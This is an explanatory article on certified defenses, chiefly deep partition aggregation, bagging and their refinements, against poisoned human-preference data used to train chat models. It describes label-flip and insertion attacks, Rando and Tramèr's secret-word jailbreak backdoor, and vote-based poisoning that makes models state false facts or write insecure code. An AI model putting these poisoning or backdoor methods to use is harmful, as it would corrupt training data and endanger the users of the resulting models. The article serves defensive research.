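# Partition-and-aggregate training as a defense against poisoned human feedback

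## How models learn from human preferences, and how that data can be poisoned

Partition-and-aggregate training is a defense against data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each bad example is in only one part, so it can affect only one model's vote, and the margin of the vote gives a provable bound on how many bad examples it would take to change the prediction. Researchers developed the method for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list.

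Chat assistants learn much of their behavior from people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Because these judgments come from many people and are hard to check, partition-and-aggregate training is a natural defense to try. It is awkward to apply, though, because the data are comparisons and the output is free text.

### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference pair, or comparison, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response the annotator preferred. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" One response is to blot the spot and dab it with cold water and a little mild detergent. The other is to pour on household bleach, which ruins wool. The annotator picks the detergent response, which adds one preference pair to the dataset.

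To train on such verdicts, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that only the difference between two rewards decides how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

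When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Under the model, then, some honest annotators will pick the worse response. Real annotators do often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

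Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so developers train a second network to estimate them. This reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $D$ for the set of comparisons. The reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, learns by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

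The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking produced a comparison for every pair of responses, 6 to 36 in all. One dishonest ranking could therefore corrupt up to 36 comparisons.

The last stage trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy toward higher scores. Left alone, this process would push the policy into strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Developers therefore charge a penalty for leaving the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

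$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

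It is also cumbersome, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

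where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

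Here $a(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to write the response $y$.

According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), DPO has become especially popular for training on a fixed, previously collected dataset. In DPO, an attacker's corrupted comparison affects the policy directly, whereas in RLHF it has to distort the reward model first.

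### Who supplies the comparisons

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, screened them with a test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Such close supervision is harder with more workers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI had thousands of contractors and that several lost the work because they had let AI do it. A developer can therefore pay for human judgments and receive something else, although this kind of cheating is not poisoning.

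Developers often reach annotators through specialist firms. One of them, Mercor, recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors to supply expert judgment, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026). In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor through a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). They stole data rather than tampering with labels, but they had gained access to a company that several leading developers rely on for training data.

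Providers also train on feedback from ordinary users, assuming that the honest majority dilutes any one person's bad votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in simulation on a 7-billion-parameter model. The attacker could only write prompts and upvote or downvote responses. A few hundred such interactions made the model assert invented facts or write insecure code for all users, while its scores on a standard test of general ability hardly changed.

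Many developers collect no comparisons of their own. Good comparisons are expensive because someone has to pay the annotators, as *Best-of-Venom* (2024) points out, so developers are tempted to download a public dataset instead, which may contain poisoned comparisons. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that instruction and preference data often come from third parties and that developers cannot always verify the data's integrity.

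### What an attacker can change

The smallest change is a label flip, which swaps the preferred and rejected responses without changing their text. In the wool-rug example, the dataset would record that the annotator preferred the bleach. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this attack because labels are the easiest part of the data to change, since the developer usually fixes the texts before any annotator sees them. The attacker may create fake accounts, plant malware that answers on a user's behalf, or bribe hired annotators. All of these take money or effort, so it is reasonable to assume an attacker budget, which limits the number of training items or annotators the attacker may change. Some papers give the budget as a share of the dataset instead.

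A flipped label does more harm than the loss of one honest label. Both losses above give a comparison more weight the more the model's current ordering conflicts with its label. Suppose the model already puts the detergent ahead of the bleach by a reward gap of 3. The honest pair then gets a weight of only $\sigma(-3)$, about 0.05, because the model already orders it correctly. Flipping the label raises the weight to $\sigma(3)$, about 0.95, and pushes the model in the opposite direction. This weighting makes learning efficient on clean data, but here it gives the flipped pair about twenty times the force of the honest one.

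Attackers with more access can insert new pairs or edit existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes insertion from flipping because the two attackers face different constraints. An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset, while one who inserts pairs can write the prompt and both responses to suit the attack. *Best-of-Venom* studies insertion attacks. A defense that works against flips may fail against insertions, so any guarantee has to specify which changes it covers.

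Many attacks aim to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a phrase or pattern the attacker has chosen. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word, and marks the more harmful response as the better one. They simulated this by adding the word to prompts in an existing dataset and swapping the labels, so their attack combined an edit with a flip. An attacker who can only flip labels would have to use a phrase already in the prompts as the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is how often the poisoned model shows the planted behavior when the trigger is present. Published experiments have poisoned from a fraction of a percent to several percent of the data.

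Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the output at all, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces what the attacker intended. Wu and colleagues consider targeted attacks that make a chosen outcome more likely, such as a harmful response, or less likely, such as vaccine information in answer to a question about an infectious disease. For a classifier with two labels, the distinction disappears because any change produces the other label. The distinction matters a great deal for text. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) give the example of a 100-token response drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text). There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses, and nearly all of them are useless to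 any attacker.

### Tested defenses and proven ones

Most defenses against poisoning of language models are empirical. Their designers run known attacks with and without the defense and report how much the attacks' success rate falls. Ghitu and Wicker list several, including detecting poisoned data, merging models, and training on adversarial examples. Test results like these are useful, but they cover only the attacks tested, and a future attacker can study the defense before designing a new attack.

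A certificate is a proof that a given output stays the same under every attack within a stated budget. Let $f_D$ be the model that results from training on the dataset $D$, and let $\mathcal{B}_k(D)$ contain every dataset that an attacker could make from $D$ with at most $k$ changes. A certificate for the input $x$ establishes that

$$f_{\tilde D}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde D \in \mathcal{B}_k(D)$$

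Trial and error cannot establish this, because with 100,000 comparisons and a budget of ten flips there are more than $10^{43}$ ways to choose the flips, and each would need its own training run. The proof has to come from the structure of the training procedure. Such a proof holds even against an attacker who knows the dataset, the architecture and the defense. A certificate guarantees only that the attacker cannot change the output of the model trained on $D$, even if that output is bad advice about wool rugs.

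Poisoned comparisons are hard to filter out because it is unclear what should count as suspicious. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) observed that the questions put to annotators have no unambiguous right answer, and Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably separate a poisoned label from an unusual opinion. Honest labelers disagree on about 27% of comparisons, so a filter that drops every odd-looking label will also drop a lot of honest data. Testing the finished model doesn't help much either. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models kept their accuracy on clean test pairs even with a tenth of the training data corrupted, because the damage showed only when the trigger was present. Wu and colleagues also tried several defenses built for other kinds of poisoning, but in their safety-training experiment the attack still succeeded nearly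 every time.

Even a much better filter would not give a certificate by itself. An attacker who knows the filtering rule can choose changes that pass it. If the rule depends on the data, as in outlier detection, planted items can even shift it so that it discards honest pairs. Filtering may well reduce the number of poisoned items that reach the training run, but a certificate needs a bound on how much the remaining ones can change the trained model. Ordinary training provides no such bound, because a single comparison can affect every parameter.

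Voting among separately trained models limits the effect of poisoned data on classifiers, where each training example affects only one vote and the vote is over a short list of labels. Preference training doesn't match these conditions well. One annotator's ranking can become dozens of comparisons, a reward model outputs a number rather than a label, and in RLHF another model then trains on those numbers. Ghitu and Wicker add that a language model generates each token based on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay fixed, and an attacker who changes the third breaks that assumption. A guarantee built for classifiers may therefore not hold for a pipeline that learns from comparisons and produces text.

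## Deep partition aggregation: splitting the data, voting, and the proof

The guarantee is easiest to follow for classifiers. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) adapted a defense against attackers who alter the input image rather than the training data. That defense makes many copies of an image, blanks out a different random set of pixels in each, and takes a vote over the classifier's answers. An altered pixel can affect the answers only for copies that still show it. Levine and Feizi's method, DPA, hides training examples instead of pixels, so each model in the ensemble is trained on only a small part of the training set.

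### From one training set to many models

The defender chooses the number of shards, $k$, and a hash function $h$, a fixed rule that turns any digital item into a whole number. (The attacker budget, written $k$ above, is $r$ from here on.) Item $t$ goes into the shard whose number is the remainder when $h(t)$ is divided by $k$. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as $h$. If an image's pixels sum to 91,347 and there are 20 shards, the remainder is 7, so the image goes into shard 7.

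The hash must depend only on the item itself. If the defender instead assigned items to each shard in turn, an attacker who inserted one item at the start would move every later item to the next shard and change the training data for all 20 models. With a hash, the honest items stay in the same shards whatever the attacker inserts, deletes or reorders.

A sum of pixels is easy to manipulate, since brightening a few pixels can move an image to another shard. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, report that the use of this sum led some researchers to assume, wrongly, that attackers can easily pick which base model to poison. Their own hash multiplies each pixel value by a randomly drawn weight before summing. On 1.28 million images, the chance that any two would share a hash value was about $10^{-17}$. Such a hash makes it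 harder to target a particular shard, but the proof holds even if every poisoned item lands where it does the most harm.

Next, the defender trains one base model on each shard. Neural network training normally uses random initial weights, random image crops and a random order of examples, so two runs on the same shard can produce models that disagree about an input. A vote could then change even though the attacker never touched its shard, and the number of changed shards would no longer limit the number of changed votes. Levine and Feizi therefore made training deterministic by fixing the random seed, the number from which the software derives all its "random" choices. They also sorted each shard before training, because the order of the examples affects the result and an attacker may be able to rearrange the file.

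Each base model used its shard number as its random seed. The proof also holds if all the models share one seed, but they then seemed more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. On MNIST, a standard training set of 60,000 handwritten digits, an ensemble of 3,000 models reached 93.36% accuracy with separate seeds and 92.90% with a shared one.

Poison can also spread between shards through shared preprocessing. Levine and Feizi started from image code that rescaled every image with constants computed from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have altered the input to every base model. They computed the constants separately for each shard instead.

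To classify a new input, each base model votes for one label, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes, even if it gets less than half of them. Ties go to the label that comes first in the list of labels.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of base models that vote for label $c$ on input $x$, and let $c$ be the winner. The theorem gives a certified radius of

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

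$\rho(x)$ is half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down. The term $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival $c'$ comes earlier in the list and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's answer on $x$ stays the same as long as the attacker inserts or deletes at most $\rho(x)$ items.

For the proof, suppose the attacker inserts or deletes $r$ items. Each item's hash value assigns it to one shard, so at most $r$ shards change. Every other shard contains the same items as before, so deterministic training produces the same model, which casts the same vote. At most $r$ votes therefore change. In the worst case, each changed vote moves from the winner to the closest rival, which reduces the gap by two, so $r$ changes reduce it by at most $2r$. The winner still wins if the remaining gap is at least zero, or at least one against a rival that wins ties. Solving for $r$ gives the formula.

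This argument holds regardless of the network's architecture, what the poisoned items look like, or how the attacker found them. But it makes a very pessimistic assumption. As Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) explain for label flips in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, it assumes that a single flip is enough to change a base model's vote. A model trained on thousands of examples will usually withstand more than one flip, so the true radius is often larger than the certified one.

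In the wool rug example, if 14 of 20 base models vote for the detergent response and six for the bleach response, the gap is 8. If ties go to detergent, the radius is 4, because switching four votes to bleach makes the count 10 to 10 and detergent still wins, while switching a fifth makes it 9 to 11. If ties go to bleach, detergent loses when the fourth vote switches, and the formula gives $\lfloor (8-1)/2 \rfloor = 3$. Ghitu and Wicker use a slightly stricter condition, a gap of at least $2r+1$, which never relies on a favorable tie and gives 3 in both cases.

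The radius can't exceed $k/2$, because even a unanimous ensemble has a gap of only $k$ votes to none. With 20 shards, the radius is at most 10 changes, whether the training set has a thousand items or a million. To withstand changes to 1% of a dataset, a defender needs at least two shards for every item in that 1%, which leaves an average of at most 50 items per shard. A bigger dataset doesn't relax this limit, because the number of poisoned items grows in proportion.

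The definition of a certificate starts from the clean dataset, which the defender may not have. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) point out in *BagFlip* that the guarantee holds equally when it starts from the dataset the defender does have. If the votes on that dataset give a radius of 4, every dataset within four changes of it produces the same answer. This includes the clean dataset, provided the attacker made no more than four changes.

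An attack can shrink the margin without changing the answer. Suppose the clean vote is 14 to 6 for detergent and the attacker turns three votes. Detergent still wins, 11 to 9, but the radius is now 1 at best, so the defender can no longer certify the answer against the three changes the attacker made. An attacker who turned all 14 detergent votes would produce a unanimous vote for bleach, with a radius of 9 or 10 depending on the tie rule. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because turning 14 votes takes at least 14 changes, which puts the clean dataset outside that radius. A large radius is therefore reassuring only if there are independent reasons to believe the attacker made fewer changes than that.

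### Which changes count, and how often

Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean dataset $D$ and the poisoned one $\tilde D$, which is the number of items that appear in one of them but not in both:

$$|D \ominus \tilde D| = |D \setminus \tilde D| + |\tilde D \setminus D|$$

Each insertion or deletion counts once toward the radius. An edit counts twice, as one deletion and one insertion, because it can corrupt two base models. The old version disappears from one shard, and the new version may land in another. In the rug example, a radius of 4 covers four insertions or two edits, while a radius of 3 covers three insertions but only one edit. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), a later defense built on DPA, applies the same rule. To count a prediction as safe against edits to 0.1% of the training set, it requires a radius of 0.2% of the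 set.

Flipping a label is also an edit, but it can affect two shards only if the hash includes the label, since the item may then move to a different shard. The pixel sum ignores the label, so a relabeled image stays in its shard and can corrupt only one base model, although the symmetric difference is still two.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, state the theorem in terms of the number of changes and how many shards each can affect. The defender chooses what counts as one change, then multiplies the number of changes by the most shards that one change can affect. The answer is safe if the product is no larger than $\rho(x)$. In this version, only the data that the attacker might alter needs splitting, and every base model can train on all the data known to be clean. The hash may also use the clean data, as long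 as no alterable item affects which shard another is assigned to. Gosch and colleagues wrote this version for graphs, in which an attacker may add links or relabel nodes, but it applies to any data that is partly trustworthy. For preference pairs, too, the right way to count changes depends on what the defender hashes.

### When the attacker can only flip labels

If the attacker can change only labels, the images can be trusted. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised variant of DPA, SS-DPA, therefore trains every base model on all the images but only the labels in its own shard. They first trained one network on the unlabeled images to extract visual features. On MNIST, this network learned by predicting how far an image had been rotated. They then trained each base model to predict labels from those features, using the labels in its shard. The feature network needs training only once, however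 many shards there are.

Trustworthy images also make it possible to split the data evenly. SS-DPA sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to shards in turn. This works against label flips, which can't change the order of the images, but not against insertions. Equal shards help because a model tends to lose more accuracy from missing examples than it gains from the same number of extra ones. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, assigning the images this way instead of by hashing raised the median radius from 460 flips to 485.

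The formula for the radius is unchanged, and each label flip counts once because it affects only one shard. But the guarantee covers fewer attacks, since a single inserted image could alter the shared features and shift the sorted order, and so affect every base model. An SS-DPA certificate for 392 label flips therefore doesn't cover the insertion of even one image.

Levine and Feizi tested an extreme case of the variant on a simple task, telling handwritten ones from sevens. They gave each of the 13,007 training images its own shard, so every base model had exactly one label. A clustering algorithm first sorted the images into two groups without using their labels. Each base model then applied its one label to the group containing its image and the other label to the other group. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952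 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. The radius was close to half the dataset because the clustering had already largely separated the two digits, and the labels were needed only to identify which group was which.

### The founding measurements

Levine and Feizi summarized each experiment by its median radius, the largest attack size at which the ensemble gives a correct and certified answer on at least half of the test images. The certificates are pointwise, so the attacker may choose a different set of poisoned items, up to the full attack size, for each test image. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, a training set of 50,000 small color photos in ten classes. The table gives radii in insertions or deletions for DPA and in label flips for SS-DPA.

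| Dataset | Method | Shards | Median radius | Ensemble accuracy | Average base model accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | DPA | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | DPA | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| MNIST | SS-DPA | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% | 57.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | DPA | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | DPA | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | DPA | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
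| CIFAR-10 | SS-DPA | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | SS-DPA | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |

With 3,000 shards, each MNIST model saw about 20 digits and was right only half the time. The ensemble did far better because the wrong votes were split among the nine other digits. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from a few examples. Going from 50 shards to 250 raised the maximum possible radius from 25 to 125 but lowered the median from 9 to 5, because weaker base models agree less often. At 1,000 shards, the ensemble was wrong on more than half of the test images, so it had no median radius. DPA's best median on CIFAR-10, 9, covers only four edited images out of 50,000.

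Shared features removed most of this problem. SS-DPA's median certificate on CIFAR-10 rose from 25 label flips with 50 shards to 392 with 1,000, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The best earlier certificate against label flips had reached 175.

These were the first certificates against arbitrary insertions and deletions, and later work has improved on them. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop the assumption that one flip is enough to change a base model's vote and calculate how many flips each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10 with very wide networks, they certified 26.5% more flips with 10 shards than with 1,000.

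### What the certificate means for an input with a trigger

DPA's theorem compares two training sets on the same input. In a backdoor attack the input changes as well, because the attacker adds a trigger to it. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the same input with the trigger, and $f_D$ the ensemble trained on the clean dataset $D$. If $x'$ has a large enough radius, the theorem guarantees that

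$$f_{\tilde D}(x') = f_D(x')$$

The poisoned ensemble gives the same answer to the triggered input as a clean-data ensemble would give to that same triggered input. *BagFlip* defines robustness to backdoors more strictly:

$$f_{\tilde D}(x') = f_D(x)$$

Here the triggered input $x'$ must get the same answer that the original input $x$ would get from a model trained on clean data. The two guarantees coincide when $f_D(x') = f_D(x)$, that is, when the trigger doesn't change the clean model's answer.

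Researchers describe DPA's protection differently depending on whether they accept that condition. Wang and Feizi count backdoors as covered, explicitly assuming that the trigger fails unless the attacker has also poisoned the training data. Ghitu and Wicker treat triggers as a possible result of poisoning and don't let their attacker alter inputs separately. They list triggered backdoors as an open challenge. In *PECAN*, Zhang and colleagues write that DPA cannot defend against backdoor attacks at all. None of them disputes the theorem, but they differ over what is reasonable to assume about the trigger, which depends on the attack.

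Wang and Feizi's experiments include a trigger that meets their condition. They put a black square in the center of some training images, relabeled those images as the attacker's target class, and then put the same square on the test images. With a one-pixel square and only 32 poisoned images, an undefended model assigned 0.12% of the triggered test images to the target class. About 0.1% would belong to that class anyway, since there were 1,000 classes, so the pixel evidently had no effect of its own. With 1,281 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 67.36% of the time against the undefended model but only 0.35% of the time against a 16-shard ensemble. The certificate for 16 shards covers at most eight changes, far fewer than the 1,281 made here. The ensemble's resistance depends on how hard the trigger is to learn. With a square 16 pixels wide and the same number of poisoned images, the attack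 succeeded against the ensemble 99% of the time.

*PECAN* reports a malware-detection test in which the condition fails badly. The attacker altered 0.1% of the training files so that the model would treat certain feature values as signs of harmless software, then gave malware those values. With only three features changed, the attack succeeded 67.16% of the time against an undefended model and 33.91% of the time against DPA with 3,000 shards. The second figure counts only answers whose radius was large enough to cover the poisoning. By the theorem, an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes on those files, so the trigger was enough to fool it without any poison. The certificates correctly guaranteed that the poisoning had not changed these answers, even though the answers were wrong.

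PECAN closes this gap by also checking whether changes to the input could alter each base model's vote. If it cannot prove that every trigger up to a stated size leaves a model's vote unchanged, it counts that model against the winner. This cut the attack success rate on malware to 2.19%, but PECAN gave no answer on 68.35% of the triggered malware and 56.42% of ordinary test files. It also requires the defender to set a limit on how much a trigger can change the input.

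For a chat assistant, the value of a DPA-style guarantee depends on the trigger the attacker chooses. Rando and Tramèr's secret word, added to the end of a harmful request, would probably have little effect on a model trained on clean comparisons, so the guarantee would be useful against it. But an attacker can also choose a trigger that is itself a jailbreak, meaning that it gets harmful answers even from a clean model. The certificate then guarantees only that the poisoned ensemble gives the same harmful answer as a clean one.

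## Bagging certificates and later ways to prove more from the same votes

Deep partition aggregation requires disjoint shards and exactly repeatable training. Also in 2020, Jia, Cao and Gong's *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* proved a similar guarantee for bagging, which requires neither. Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating), a method from 1996, draws many random samples from the training set, trains a base model on each, and takes a vote over their predictions. A poisoned item can appear in several samples, but if the samples are small, most won't contain it.

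### Random samples instead of shards

Suppose the training set has $N$ items, and the defender draws $s$ of them at random for each base model, with replacement, so the same item can come up twice. If the attacker edits $r$ items, each draw misses them with probability $1-r/N$. The chance that a sample contains at least one edited item is therefore

$$q = 1-\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)^{s}$$

With MNIST's 60,000 images, samples of 100 and 100 edits, $q$ is 15.4%.

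Let $p_1$ be the probability that a model trained on a random clean sample votes for the winning label, and $p_2$ the same probability for the runner-up. At worst, every sample containing an edited item moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then loses $q$ and the runner-up gains $q$, so the answer survives if $p_1-p_2 > 2q$. Solving for the number of edits gives

$$r < N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}\right)^{1/s}\right)$$

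In the MNIST example, a lead of 40 percentage points gives a radius of 133 edits. For attackers who can only insert or only delete items, the corresponding formulas give 202 insertions or 305 deletions. Edits do the most damage because each one removes an honest item and adds a poisoned one. Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from $p_1$ and $p_2$ without assumptions about how the base models learn.

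Nobody can compute $p_1$ and $p_2$ exactly, since there are about $10^{478}$ ways to draw 100 images from 60,000. The defender has to estimate them from a limited number of trained models, and an unlucky set of samples can make the winner look stronger than it is. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models, counted the votes, and used a lower confidence limit for $p_1$ and an upper one for $p_2$. They set the limits so that the chance of even one wrong radius among 10,000 test images was at most 0.1%. Even when all 1,000 models agree, the lower limit for $p_1$ is only 98.2%, which reduces the radius from the 414 edits that exact knowledge would allow to 393. If the two limits overlap, the ensemble gives no answer.

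With samples of 100, the method correctly classified 91.1% of MNIST test images and certified those predictions against 100 changes of any kind. This was a big advance in 2020, because the older certificates that Jia and colleagues tested covered no images under the same attack, even on the easier task of telling ones from sevens.

Disjoint shards did about as well as bagging on MNIST. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi report that DPA with 1,200 shards certified 92.11% of test images against 100 insertions or deletions. But an edit counts twice against a shard certificate and only once against a bagging certificate, so DPA certified 86.45% against 100 edits. On CIFAR-10, DPA certified more than 46% of images against 10 insertions or deletions and about 34% against 20, while random sampling stayed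 below 40% and 25%, respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that disjoint shards work better, but this is less clear for edits, because DPA's 34% at 20 insertions or deletions covers only 10 edits.

Bagging doesn't need deterministic training, which helps when the same training run gives slightly different results on different hardware. In exchange, its guarantee can fail. Wang and colleagues point out that the error limit covers a fixed set of test inputs, but a deployed service keeps receiving new ones, so the chance that it has issued at least one wrong certificate keeps growing.

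Bagging can handle comparisons because it works with two labels, but it also needs many models, and a developer might afford only 20 fine-tuned language models. Suppose those 20 models vote on 1,000 test comparisons and the developer wants the same 99.9% confidence. Even when all 20 agree, the lower limit for $p_1$ is 48.4%, so bagging certifies nothing. Twenty models trained on disjoint shards would get a radius of 9 or 10 from the same unanimous vote.

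### Using each item several times

Finite Aggregation, by Wang and colleagues, lets training sets overlap while keeping certificates that hold with certainty. It uses a hash to split the data into $kd$ small parts and a fixed rule to copy each part into $d$ of $kd$ training sets. Each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data, and each item still reaches $1/k$ of the models. With $d=1$, the method is the same as DPA.

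The overlap helps because the defender knows which models share an item and how each of them votes. Suppose models trained on six disjoint shards vote 4 to 2 for the detergent response in the wool-rug example. One poisoned item can make the vote 3 to 3, and detergent may lose the tie. With $d=3$ there are 18 models, which might vote 12 to 6, and a poisoned item reaches three of them. If every such group of three contains two detergent votes and one bleach vote, the attacker can flip only the two detergent votes, and detergent still wins 10 to 8.

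In general, let $c$ be the winner and $c'$ a rival. For each part $j$, the defender adds up how much the models that use it could shrink the winner's lead:

$$L_j = \sum_{i \text{ uses } j}\big(1+\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)=c]-\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)=c']\big)$$

A model $f_i$ adds 2 to $L_j$ if it votes for the winner, 0 if it votes for the rival, and 1 if it votes for any other label. The answer is safe from $r$ insertions or deletions if, for every rival, the $r$ largest values of $L_j$ add up to no more than the winner's lead over that rival, less one vote if the rival wins ties. This helps little when the ensemble is nearly unanimous, because almost every model that the poison reaches votes for the winner and so adds the full 2.

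With $d$ up to 32, the method raised the share of test images that the ensemble classified correctly with a certificate by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photos. Accuracy on clean data barely changed, but training took $d$ times as much computation. Since the method uses only the votes and the record of which model saw which part, it also works for comparisons. Training 32 times as many language models for a gain of a few points would be hard to justify.

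### A second round between the top two

When there are many labels, a plain vote wastes information. A model that votes for "deer" may still rate "cat" far above "dog", but its vote doesn't help cat beat dog. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these preferences by adding a second round. The first round finds the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

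Suppose 11 models cast five votes for cat, four for dog, one for deer and one for bird. In a plain vote, one poisoned item can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and make dog win. If the deer and bird models both rank cat above dog, cat leads dog 7 to 4 in the second round, and still wins 6 to 5 after the same poisoning. The attacker also can't keep cat out of the second round with one change, since cat would still have four votes and neither deer nor bird could have more than two.

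The certificate has to cover both rounds. An attacker can eliminate the winner in the first round by raising two other labels above it, or get a rival into the second round and beat the winner there. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the changes each attack needs and take the smaller one. Adding the second round to plain DPA raised the certified share by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB, with no extra training.

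They report much larger gains for a "boosted" version that trains several networks on each shard from different random seeds and averages their scores. The proof still holds because each shard has one vote. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classified correctly with a certificate at $k=50$.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 insertions or deletions | 10 | 15 | 20 |
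|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07 | 46.44 | 33.46 | 19.36 |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31 | 50.31 | 36.03 | 19.93 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56 | 52.55 | 38.83 | 21.97 |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99 | 61.51 | 56.13 | 47.61 |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the averaging. On CIFAR-10, the run-off added at most 3.70 points to boosted DPA. A run-off would add nothing for preference data, because the vote is already between only two responses, but averaging several models per shard works with any number of labels.

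### How many answers one attack can change

The certificates so far are pointwise, but a real attacker has to use the same poisoned items against every test input. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how many answers a single attack can change at once.

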